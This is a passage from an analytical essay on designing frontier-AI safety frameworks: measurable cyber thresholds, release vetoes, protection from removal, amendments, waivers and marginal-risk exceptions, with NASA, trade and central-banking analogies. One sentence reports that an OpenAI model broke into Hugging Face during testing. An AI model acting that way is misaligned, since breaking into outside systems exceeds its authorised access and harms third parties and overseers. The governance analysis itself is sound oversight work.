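An unsympathetic administrator could accept every finding and do nothing about it, so some modest consequences should be automatic, such as an outside review and a 30-day freeze on wider access. Testers will feel less pressure when the consequences are this small, and other people will have time to object.

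### Rewriting a vague clause

G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, included offensive cybersecurity in an initial list of abilities it would monitor. In METR's compilation, the trigger is the point when an AI's capabilities "could facilitate cybersecurity threats, necessitating strict, proactive measures". This one entry doesn't fairly summarize G42's whole framework, but it is a good example of a threshold that leaves room for interpretation.

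Almost any software could "facilitate" an attack. An administrator could equally argue that a model facilitates nothing if criminals already have similar tools, and could call a warning label a strict measure. The numbers in the following rewrite are illustrative. It starts with a measurable proxy:

> A model has reached the cyber threshold if it completes at least 60 percent of the scenarios in Test Set A. Testers use a version of the model that does not refuse requests and give it the tools a skilled attacker would have. The threshold is the same regardless of what other companies' models can do.

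The administrator can still skip the test, rush it, or call a new model an update. The next addition deals with those:

> The company must publish a separate test result for every model, update or mode before offering it to customers or to more than 50 of its own staff. The result must be less than 90 days old when access begins, and must come from at least 21 days of testing and 2,000 hours of expert work. If the result is unclear, the company must treat the threshold as reached.

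The company still chooses the scenarios, marks the answers and decides what counts as a strict measure. The last addition gives most of that to an outsider, here called Body B:

> Body B keeps the test set secret, runs the test and publishes the finding before the company decides on a release. It answers questions about this clause within ten working days, and the stricter reading applies until it does. Once a model reaches the threshold, the company may offer it only to organisations that B has vetted. The company may offer the model more widely after an outside red team has tried for 1,000 hours and failed to get a working attack past the safeguards.

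| Addition | Readings it closes | Readings that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Every tool facilitates attacks, or none does; rivals' models already pose the danger | An update is not a new model; testing can wait; a weekend is long enough |
| Scope, minimums and presumption | Those three, and "unclear means safe" | The company may pick easy scenarios, train on them or mark generously; any measure is "strict" |
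| Outside body and fixed consequences | Those too, if B is competent and independent | Attacks outside the test set don't count; 50 staff or fewer may use an untested model |

The choice of test set matters more than the 60 percent threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex would have passed the threshold on one of its sets of simulated attacks and scored zero on another, so whether the clause applied to it would have depended on which set was used. This is the main reason to give the test set to B.

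The rewrite also slows down teams acting in good faith, since even a minor update has to wait at least three weeks. A drafter might reasonably allow a shorter test for small changes, but this would lead to new arguments about what counts as small.

The allowance for 50 staff exists because developers have to use a model before they can finish testing it. But it leaves a gap, since the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, before any release. To cover that kind of accident, a drafter would need a separate clause on the conditions under which staff may run an untested model.

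## Deciding who can stop a release and who can remove them

An outside body can find that a model is too dangerous to release, but the company's staff control the servers. Someone inside the company therefore needs the power to stop the release, and the drafter has to decide who can dismiss that person.

### Who decides now

How effective such a post would be under an unsympathetic administrator depends partly on who appoints the holder, who can remove them and on what grounds, who controls their budget and staff, and whether a release goes ahead if the holder says nothing.

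At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide alone unless a Risk Report relies heavily on the marginal risk argument, in which case the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must approve it too. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks who makes sure that management obtains those approvals before it proceeds. The board also has a safety and risk committee. In late October its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

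The current officer is harder to dismiss than another person with his title would be, because he is one of the seven co-founders who jointly control a majority of the general shareholder vote. A successor hired from outside would not have that protection, and in California, where Anthropic is based, an employer can usually dismiss an employee without giving a reason.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

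OpenAI created that committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. He left that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. OpenAI said then that the committee could delay a release until its concerns were resolved. Since October 2025, under agreements with two state attorneys general, the committee has belonged to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. OpenAI's safety chief publicly explained the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, so that case doesn't show what the committee would do if the company's leaders wanted to go ahead with a release.

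Google DeepMind requires approval from an appropriate governance body before it releases a model that has reached one of its thresholds. Version 3.0 of its framework did not name one person or committee to make the final decision, and outside reviewers could not tell who could halt a release.

| Post | Who appoints | Who can remove | Budget and staff | If the holder is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
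| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | The company | The company, under ordinary employment law | The officer allocates resources within the company's budget | The release waits |
| Trustees of the LTBT | The other trustees | The other trustees can decline to renew a one-year term | The trustees rely on briefings from the company | An ordinary release proceeds; one that needs their approval waits |
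| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leaders | OpenAI's leaders | OpenAI's leaders | The release can proceed |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | The foundation's board | The committee relies on the company's staff for test results | The release proceeds |
| Google DeepMind's review bodies | Google's management | Google's management | Google's management | The release should wait |

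Management does not choose Anthropic's trustees or the members of OpenAI's committee, but both groups depend on management for information. For most releases, both also have to notice a problem and act before the model goes out.

### The trust's majority on Anthropic's board

The trust's main power is to elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees can do this through a special class of stock called Class T, described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public. Class T carries no claim on profits and no vote on general shareholder matters.

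The trust elects four of the seven members of a full board. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the final prospectus provides for five trustees, with one position vacant at the time. The trustees choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee, and they can renew their own one-year terms indefinitely. Trustees hold no equity in the company, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement that the economist Ben Bernanke was joining the trust.

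*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. To stop an ordinary release against the chief executive's wishes, they would have to persuade their directors to intervene, or replace them with people who would. Those directors would then have to outvote the rest of the board. That could take weeks, much longer than the afternoon in which a company can release a model.

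The trust also lacks full control over one of its four seats on the seven-member board, the "designated" seat. If the trust fills that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and send the decision to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which cites TechCrunch's coverage. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee. The trust can therefore choose only three directors without a possible challenge, the same number that the founders can elect.

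Vacancies can also change who wins a board vote. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in October. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties on the board. With three directors on each side, the trust's appointees could have lost a vote they would have won with a full board. A slow search for a new director is enough to cause this, even if nobody intends it.

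### Who could overrule the trust

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust so that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), which the trust's designers wrote. The designers regarded the trust as an experiment that might need correcting. An academic paper that Fortune (2026) reported on in June treated the same provision as a kill switch for investors.

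The charter that loops examined in October had no such override. Turning Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. From this, loops inferred that any way of dissolving the trust had to be in its separate agreement, which Anthropic had not yet published.

Anthropic filed that agreement with its S-1 later in the month, along with a proposed charter that changed who holds the votes. The co-founders now jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters. Other employees receive Class E stock, which carries votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

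The voting rules now protect Anthropic well against outside investors. Amazon and Google own about 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company, but their shares carry no general vote. The founders hold 50.1 percent of that vote and ordinary shareholders hold 49.9 percent, so ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders. A hypothetical 75 percent supermajority would require the founders plus about half of the remaining votes, because (75 − 50.1) / 49.9 ≈ 0.50.

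The more plausible danger is that the founders stop believing in the risks or decide they have to race, and most of the staff agree with them. The people who could overrule the trust would then be the ones it was meant to check. If a majority of the remaining founders cannot agree on how to vote, their share of the vote generally follows the ordinary shareholders' votes, so a split would give outside investors more influence.

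Trustees can also lose interest in the risks on their own. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Its chair, Neil Shah, comes from global health, and the other three trustees that 凤凰网 lists are Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. They may have excellent judgment, but a trustee without technical knowledge has to rely on experts, and most experts on Anthropic's models work for the company.

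With one-year terms, three like-minded trustees could also replace their colleagues within a year. Longer, staggered terms would slow that, but a bad appointment would also last longer.

Few outsiders could enforce the trust agreement. Sharma reports that shareholders can do so only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. Amazon and Google presumably don't qualify despite their large holdings, because their shares have no votes. The trustees, the company and the founders' entity can also enforce the agreement, but if all of them wanted to ignore it, enforcement would depend on shareholders who had already held that 10 percent for a year.

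### When several vetoes amount to one

Suppose that k people must each approve a release, and each would give in to pressure with probability r. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them give in is

r^k

Adding more signatures is attractive because it makes it less likely that every veto fails. With r = 0.3, one veto fails 30 percent of the time, but three fail together only 2.7 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027).

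If one person appoints all three, the calculation no longer holds. The appointer can choose people who think alike, and whatever persuades or frightens one of them will probably work on the others. In the extreme case they all give in together, and the chance of failure returns to 30 percent.

Most real arrangements fall somewhere between these two cases. Let c be the chance that the holders act as a bloc, in which case they all give in with probability r. The chance that every veto fails is then

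c × r + (1 − c) × r^k

| Chance that holders act as a bloc (c) | Three holders | Six holders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 0.07% |
| 0.1 | 5.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 16.4% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |

When c is 0.5, doubling the number of holders from three to six barely reduces the chance of failure, while reducing c to 0.1 cuts it by about two-thirds. A drafter should therefore put more effort into having different people appoint the holders than into adding more of them.

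Anthropic's rule for the marginal risk argument requires approval from the chief executive, the officer, the board and the trust. These four approvals may not be independent, because the chief executive and the current officer are both co-founders and the trust chooses most of the board. If each pair acts as a bloc, then with r = 0.3 both blocs would fail 9 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent for four independent approvals. The chief executive and the officer decide on ordinary releases without the board or the trust.

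The power to dismiss people makes this worse, because an administrator can replace anyone who refuses. If each person asked has a 30 percent chance of complying, the chance of finding someone who complies within three attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. Richard Nixon needed three attempts in October 1973 to have the special prosecutor investigating him dismissed. Attorney General Elliot Richardson resigned rather than do it, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused. Robert Bork, the next in line, carried out the order. But the refusals turned the dismissal into a national scandal, and Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor.

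Extra vetoes block more safe releases, even under good leaders. If each of three independent holders wrongly blocks a safe release 10 percent of the time, about 27 percent of safe releases will be blocked (1 − 0.9³ ≈ 0.27). Two or three holders, each appointed by different people, are probably better than a long list of signatories.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On paper, OpenAI's board had more power than any of the overseers in the table. The nonprofit board controlled the whole company, its members chose their own successors, and investors could not vote them out. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with its members.

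Altman was back four days later. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes his return to an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had offered them jobs. Most of the directors who had voted to remove Altman left the board.

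The directors gave in, even though nobody had legally overruled them, because the company might have been worthless without its staff, and the staff supported the person the board had dismissed. Many employees expected to sell shares soon at a high price, and loyalty and anger at how the board acted probably mattered too. The directors had given employees very little evidence to weigh against these motives.

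The crisis is imperfect evidence of how a safety veto would work. An outside law firm later concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. A board that could point to a failed safety test and a written promise might have kept more of the staff on its side. Blocking one release might also have gone better than removing a popular chief executive.

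The episode is still a warning about Anthropic's employee votes. Giving staff a say over the designated director makes sense only if they will be a sensible check on the trust. At OpenAI, nearly all employees backed management against the board within a weekend. Staff who own shares in a company also lose money when a delay lowers its value, so a drafter can't assume that they will favor caution.

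### NASA's independent technical authority

NASA gave a safety authority its own powers and funding, then reorganized it. The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing seven astronauts, after foam damaged its wing at launch. Engineers had asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request. The managers responsible for the schedule could also waive the shuttle's technical requirements.

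The accident investigation board recommended an independent technical authority in August 2003. The authority would own the technical requirements, be the only body able to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Of the four questions, the board concentrated on who funded the authority and on ensuring that a launch could not go ahead without its approval.

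NASA gave the role to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior engineers with formal warrants. Michael Griffin became NASA's administrator in April 2005 and within about a year had moved much of the authority to the engineering organisations at the field centres. This put decisions closer to the people with the most expertise, but it also gave power to centres that depended on the programmes for much of their work. NASA kept a separate route for technical objections, but the final appeal was to the administrator.

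The arrangement faced a serious test in June 2006, at the readiness review for the shuttle Discovery. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recorded that Discovery should not fly because more foam might come loose. Griffin overruled them. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

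One safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right, but the process worked better than it had before Columbia. Two senior people said no in writing and kept their jobs, and one identifiable person was responsible for the decision. The public knew about the disagreement before the launch. But the two objectors could not stop an administrator who disagreed with them, and one who dismissed the danger altogether could have overruled them in the same way.

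### Protection from removal

The standard way to protect an official in American law is to allow removal only for stated causes. Congress limited removal of Federal Trade Commission members to cases of "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

The protection has since become much weaker. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Court struck down the same wording for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency that Mulvaney had run. A year later it applied the same reasoning to the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency. The president can therefore remove a lone agency head at will, even if Congress has provided otherwise.

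*Trump v. Slaughter* extended the dispute to commissions with several members. President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 without alleging any of the causes for removal listed in the statute. A trial judge ordered her reinstatement in July. In September the Supreme Court allowed the dismissal to stand while it considered the case, including whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, and heard argument that December. In an earlier order, the Court had suggested that the Federal Reserve might be different because of its unusual structure and history.

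The constitutional argument concerns the president's control of the executive branch, so it does not prevent a private company from promising to dismiss a safety officer only for cause. But Slaughter spent most of 2025 out of office while judges considered whether her dismissal was lawful, and a safety officer could win a similar dispute long after the model was on sale. Courts also rarely order a company to reinstate an executive. They usually award money instead, which a company with billions in revenue can easily pay.

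Directors can have stronger protection against removal. Under Delaware law, stockholders can usually remove directors without cause, but they need cause if the board is divided into groups with staggered terms, unless the charter provides otherwise. Anthropic's board will divide into three such groups with three-year terms, but KSL reports that this happens only once most of the founders have left and their special share no longer exists. Until then, the trust can remove its own directors without cause, subject to the exception for the designated seat.

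### Making a stop outlast the person who ordered it

A determined administrator can usually remove the officer who stopped a release, so it makes sense to protect the decision as well. A framework could keep the stop in force after the officer leaves and let a successor lift it only after 30 days, for example, and only by publishing reasons. The administrator would then gain nothing that month by dismissing the officer or by trying several replacements in quick succession.

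The same clause should say that no release needing the post's approval can go ahead while the post is vacant. An administrator who left it unfilled to avoid a veto would then be blocking the company's own products. A deputy, chosen in advance by the same outside appointer, would prevent an illness or resignation from halting a careful company's releases for months.

Engineers can build part of this into the release system. Anthropic has planned controls that require more than one person to authorise access to model weights, and it recommends that developers of very capable models limit even their chief executives' ability to get round internal rules. A release could similarly require two digital keys, one held by the safety officer and the other by someone the chief executive did not appoint. The chief executive could order engineers to remove this requirement, but several people would have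 to cooperate, and any of them could refuse or tell someone.

Sharma would still let leaders override a pause if they name who decided and record the reasons before the release, much as happened with Discovery. This suits a company whose leaders might have good reasons to disagree with a nervous officer, but a leader who dismisses the risks would simply sign the override. For the most dangerous releases, a drafter could require the second signature to come from an outside appointee.

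A company also has to be able to afford a stop. Sharma suggests that boards model a 90-day delay before every launch, including its effect on computing bills, customers and executives' pay. According to Zinner, Anthropic had about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments due in the year after September 2026, or about $17 billion per 90 days if spread evenly. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sale, and its existing models would continue to earn money, so it could survive a 90-day delay.

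A company with less cash might not be able to afford a delayed release, and its suppliers could then have more influence than their votes suggest. Anthropic's supplier contracts cover when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay rent, though Zinner notes that this is not evidence that any supplier has used those rights to apply pressure. A drafter can reduce the danger by requiring the company to hold enough cash for a 90-day delay and forbidding it to tie the safety officer's pay to launch dates or the share price.

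## Setting the terms for amendments, waivers and exceptions

A chief executive who can't fire the safety officer can still try to change the rule the officer applies. An amendment changes the rule for everyone from then on, while a waiver suspends it for one model or one period. The drafter has to decide who can approve each, how quickly, and what burdens to attach.

### How companies change their rules now

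Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments to the company's policy, and the board can adopt them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside comparison of the first two versions, quotes almost the same rule from version 2.0. The rule therefore survived the February 2026 rewrite, which replaced many of the commitments around it.

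Anthropic can publish a new version of the policy on the day it takes effect, which gives nobody outside the company time to object. The trustees can object when consulted about a change, but they can't block it. Since version 3.2, Anthropic has needed the trust's approval to choose an outside reviewer, so the trustees have more control over who reviews a Risk Report than over whether the policy requires reviews at all. The board could also use the same amendment procedure to remove the consultation requirement, then change everything else without consulting the trustees.

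*Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves OpenAI's release decisions to the company's leadership, and proposed changes to the framework follow the same route. A leader who wants a release can therefore also approve a change to the rule that blocks it. Google DeepMind commits to reviewing its framework at least once a year, but its published text names no outside body that must approve changes.

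Some companies now have a legal compliance document separate from their voluntary safety framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets Californian and European rules, while keeping its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. The new document has its own section on approving updates. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. A successor could loosen the voluntary document while leaving the legal one alone, so a drafter should put both under the same amendment rule.

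Anthropic's policy also contains something close to a general waiver. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company must either follow that description or report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later report. It does not need permission to deviate. Reports can be six months apart, and each can omit events from the 30 days before publication, so the public might not learn of a deviation for about seven months.

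### Why a rule that cannot bend gets broken

A rigid rule can fail even among people who support it, so removing all exceptions is not a reliable defence against an unsympathetic administrator. In its first year under its framework, Anthropic completed a round of tests three days after the three-month limit. It explained that its testers had used the extra days to improve the tests, but it then doubled the limit to six months for every later round. If the policy had allowed a single one-week extension with a published reason, Anthropic might have kept the three-month limit.

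In the same year, Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks that its policy specified for testing autonomy, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Anthropic thought the new tasks were better and may well have been right. Even sensible breaches are a problem, because staff learn from them that the policy can be set aside when someone has a good reason.

Governments had similar trouble with the euro's budget rules. Countries using the euro agreed to keep their deficits below 3 percent of national income, with fines for those that persistently failed. France and Germany went over the limit, and in November 2003 the finance ministers declined to move them closer to a fine. Governments loosened the rules in 2005. The fines were too heavy to impose on large countries, so in practice there was almost no penalty.

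### Lohmann's override

The economist Susanne Lohmann proposed a middle course in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). Governments are tempted to raise output by allowing more inflation than they promised. The public learns to expect this, so inflation rises but average output does not. One remedy is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, but such a banker responds too little to severe economic shocks. Lohmann's model lets the government overrule the banker, but imposes a penalty when it does.

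In her model, the government first chooses the banker and sets the penalty for an override. The public then forms its expectations, and a shock arrives. After the shock, the banker sets inflation, and the government either accepts the decision or incurs the penalty and replaces it.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows what follows. Let S be the total pressure for looser policy, and let π be inflation. The government's loss is

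π² + (S − π)²

The first term is the harm from inflation and the second is the harm from weak output. The government's loss is smallest at π = S/2. A banker who gives inflation three times as much weight as the government does prefers π = S/4. If inflation differs from the government's preferred level by g, the government loses an extra 2g². If overruling the banker adds 2 to the government's loss, the government will do so only when g is more than 1.

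| Pressure (S) | Government wants | Banker prefers | Government's gain from overruling that preference | Banker actually sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 12 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 5 |

When shocks are small, the banker does as she likes, because the government would lose more than it gained by overriding her. When they are large, she gives just enough ground that an override still isn't worthwhile. The best penalty for an override is above zero, since the government would otherwise be in charge, but finite, so that someone can still respond to a disaster.

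The government never uses its override in this model. If safety officers behave similarly, an empty register of overrides could mean that the chief executive respects the officer, or that the officer gives in first whenever a lot of money is at stake. A framework should therefore require the company to keep the officer's first written recommendation and any later changes to it, and to show both to an outside reviewer.

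The model fits an unsympathetic administrator badly in one respect. The government in Lohmann's model shares the public's goals and is only tempted to depart from them, so strong pressure to override usually reflects a real emergency. A chief executive who thinks the risks are imaginary might feel the same pressure from the prospect of a profitable quarter. Willingness to accept a penalty for an exception therefore shows how much the executive wants it, but not whether it is justified.

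### Escape clauses that keep an agreement alive

B. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner studied a related problem in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Governments that promise low tariffs can't predict when a domestic industry will demand protection. Without an exception, a government under enough pressure breaks the agreement, its partners retaliate, and cooperation may collapse. With an escape clause, it can temporarily suspend its promise, accept a penalty, and later resume compliance. The clause also makes governments more willing to sign.

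The cost keeps them from using the clause every time an industry complains, but it can't be unlimited. In simplified form, a government will prefer the clause to secret cheating only if

k < pF

where k is the price of the clause, p is the chance that somebody catches a breach, and F is the loss from getting caught. If F is 400 and p is 0.5, any price above 200 makes cheating the better bet. The drafter of a safety framework can therefore charge more for a waiver if outsiders are good at detecting breaches.

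World Trade Organization rules let a government restrict a damaging surge of imports after an investigation, at first for up to four years. If the government offers its trading partners no compensation, they may eventually retaliate. In March 2002 the United States put tariffs of up to 30 percent on steel, planned to last three years. It lost a legal challenge, the European Union prepared to retaliate, and President Bush lifted the tariffs in December 2003. The trading system survived the dispute, but a mistaken tariff is much easier to reverse than the release of a dangerous model, so a safety framework can't rely on penalties that arrive 20 months later.

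### What makes constitutions last

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton examined national constitutions written since 1789 and found that the typical one had an expected lifespan of about 19 years. Thomas Jefferson thought a constitution should remain in force for the same length of time before a new generation reconsidered it.

Constitutions tended to last longer if they were easier to amend, more detailed, and made with the participation of more groups. The proposed explanation for the effect of easier amendment is that people who can't adjust a constitution to new conditions eventually replace it. Detail may help because writing it makes the parties negotiate and invest in the result. This gives some support to drafters who prefer exact duties to broad principles.

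These are correlations between countries, and stable countries may find it easier both to amend a constitution and to keep it. Ginsburg and Melton later argued that a country's habits of amendment mattered more than its formal procedure. The finding is also hard to apply to frameworks, because a constitution counts as surviving however much its contents change. Anthropic's policy has survived in that sense since 2023. A drafter who wants particular safeguards to last has to protect them separately from the document itself.

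### Making it harder to loosen than to tighten

The simplest protection is for a company to publish a proposed change in advance, perhaps 60 days before the board votes, so that employees, customers and regulators can respond. Anthropic issued four revisions in the 134 days after version 3.0 in 2026, about one every 34 days, so some notice periods would have overlapped. The company might then have combined the changes into one large rewrite that was harder to follow. An administrator could also avoid the wait by reinterpreting the existing text.

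A one-way rule reduces this burden by requiring notice only for changes that loosen the framework, but it can be hard to decide which changes those are. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy tightened one rule and loosened another, requiring the company to disclose every redaction but letting it show unredacted reports to fewer staff. A company can also call a change a clarification, as Anthropic did with its April revision of the AI research threshold. So the board should vote on each change separately, and an outsider should decide which ones loosen the framework. Doubtful cases should go through the slower procedure.

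Good leaders can still exceed the rules without amending them. In November, Anthropic delayed the release of its new model and limited employees' use of it, and Johnson reports that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay in January. Amodei hopes to formalise such steps over time. A drafter could go further and turn any safeguard that a company has used for six months into a new minimum. But leaders might be reluctant to try new safeguards, such as Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait, if they couldn't drop the ones that proved useless.

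Delaying when a change takes effect removes much of the reason to loosen a rule in a hurry. Under the Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, a change in the pay of members of Congress takes effect only after the next House election, so members can't immediately vote themselves a raise. A framework could similarly apply looser rules only to models whose training begins after the change. The administrator might try to get around this by calling the last stage of training a new model, so an outsider needs to see the records of when training began.

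A large developer nearly always has a model under evaluation, so a ban on amending the framework during evaluations would almost never lift. It is more practical to let the company amend the text but hold each model to the version in force when its training began. OpenAI did something similar in August, when it judged Astra by the old thresholds while rewriting its framework.

Anthropic's July amendment changed the definition of the AI research threshold. According to Zinner, METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the new definition took effect. Nothing suggests that the company timed the change to avoid a finding, but outsiders would have had less reason to wonder about the timing had the old definition still applied to models already in training.

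A supermajority requirement makes the policy harder to loosen if the directors have different backers. On a full Anthropic board, requiring five votes would prevent either the trust's four directors or the founders' three from loosening the policy alone. The text should specify five votes rather than two-thirds of those present, because two-thirds would be only four if one seat were empty. The requirement achieves little if one person effectively chooses all seven directors, just as several vetoes can amount to one if the same person chooses everyone who holds them.

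Outside consent is stronger because the company can't obtain it by replacing its own directors. At Anthropic, the trust is the obvious body to give that consent, but Mowshowitz concluded that founders and employees together can overrule it. An outside body might also refuse every change out of caution, or withhold consent to bargain for something unrelated. Requiring it to answer by a deadline and give reasons for any refusal would limit both problems.

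The procedure the drafter chooses should also apply to changes to the procedure itself. Otherwise, an administrator who has only four of the five required votes can use those four to abolish the requirement.

### Waivers that end and reasons that people can read

A waiver should cover one named model and one named duty, and should expire. Expiry isn't enough if renewal becomes routine. After damage to the seals on its booster rockets in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on further shuttle launches, then waived it for flight after flight until Challenger broke apart in January 1986. Each waiver was temporary, but together they had nearly the same effect as repealing the constraint. A framework could allow at most one renewal and require someone other than the original approver to grant it.

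The company should publish its reasons for each waiver or amendment, including what evidence would have changed its decision. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear risks and a reference to cyber operations, which it had previously kept under assessment. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy and guessed that the company now thought these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Less than two months later, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. If Anthropic had published its reasons, readers could have asked whether those about cyber operations still held.

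An unsympathetic administrator can write a bland explanation. Reasons are more useful if the safety officer has to publish a separate statement agreeing or disagreeing, since the administrator must then either get the officer's support or explain why they don't have it.

### How a marginal risk argument can swallow a framework

Companies most often write exceptions that depend on what their competitors do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's could extend even to a model with "critical risk". Such exceptions make some sense, because if anyone can already download a model that gives dangerous advice, withholding an equally capable one protects very few people.

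The argument becomes circular when several companies use it. The first company releases because the second is about to, and the second then cites the first company's release. Each can truthfully claim to have added little, even though neither model would have been on the market if both had waited.

Small increases also accumulate. Suppose that each release raises the total danger by 10 percent over the level before it. After ten releases, the danger is

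1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times its original level, although every company added "only" 10 percent. A promise to remain better than average doesn't prevent this. AINews describes one condition of OpenAI's exception as keeping safeguards more protective than the industry norm. If other companies weaken theirs, OpenAI could weaken its own and still meet that condition.

Another problem is that the company itself estimates how much risk its model adds. Williams and Freund point out that a company relying on its escape clause has a reason to argue that its model adds little risk, even when it adds a lot.

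Anthropic has partly limited such arguments. If it judges that the industry's overall risk is high and relies even partly on a comparison with rivals, its Risk Report must compare their capabilities and safeguards with its own and explain how this affected the decision. The report must also set out the benefits of going ahead and describe what the company did to encourage regulation. But the board and the trust must give extra approval only if the comparison "plays a major role", so an administrator could avoid the vote by calling the role minor.

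A drafter could replace "major role" with a test. The safety officer deletes every reference to competitors from the case for release and asks whether the remaining argument meets the framework's standard. If it doesn't, the company needs outside consent. Even with that consent, a competitor's model should count as a reason for release only if the public can already use it, because rumours about a rival's plans are easy to find but hard to check.

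The framework should also limit the total increase in risk across releases. If the cap were 25 percent above the risk on a fixed date, two successive releases that each raised risk by 10 percent would stay under it (1.1² = 1.21), but a third would exceed it (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). Nobody can measure catastrophic risk this precisely, but a rough score that an outside body keeps from one release to the next would at least stop the company from resetting the baseline each time.

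### A rival releases first

Suppose a framework requires a developer to spend 30 more days improving its misuse filters before releasing a new model. A competitor releases a similar model with weaker filters, and the developer's chief executive asks for a waiver.

If the chief executive can invoke an escape clause just by declaring that a competitor's protections are weaker, any gain from releasing early is enough to make a waiver worthwhile. The competitor can then cite that release when its own next model is due, and neither waiver has an end date.

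Under a costly clause, an outside body first confirms that the competitor's model is public and comparable. The waiver lasts 30 days, after which the filters must be ready or the developer must withdraw the model. Every day waived adds two days to the waiting period for the developer's next model. If each day of that later delay costs $4 million, the price is

30 × 2 × $4 million = $240 million

| Situation | Gain from releasing 30 days early | Free clause | Costly clause |
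|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet season, worth $3 million a day | $90 million | The developer releases | The developer waits |
| Main selling season, worth $12 million a day | $360 million | The developer releases | The developer releases and accepts the later delay |

As in Lohmann's model, the burden attached to a waiver deters a developer that only slightly wants one, but not a developer that wants one badly. This also helps the framework survive, because the developer that badly wants a waiver can proceed lawfully and the 30-day rule still applies to its next model.

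In the second case, the administrator's beliefs matter. A chief executive who expects the early release to cause $200 million of harm, and counts that harm as a cost, would count $440 million in total and wait. One who thinks the danger is imaginary would count only the $240 million and go ahead. Doubling the price would stop the disbeliever here, but it might also make a secret breach more attractive. The outside body should therefore be able to refuse a waiver for the most dangerous abilities, whatever the price.

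The developer could also try to cancel the later delay after releasing early. To prevent that, it could deposit the $240 million with a third party and get the money back only after holding its next model for the full wait. Waivers should never cover publishing a model's weights, because the developer couldn't withdraw the weights when the 30 days ended.

A competitor's release can create a real emergency, for example if criminals use the competitor's model to attack hospitals. The developer could then use a separate exception to give its own model only to vetted defenders, free of charge, much as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

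### The case against entrenchment

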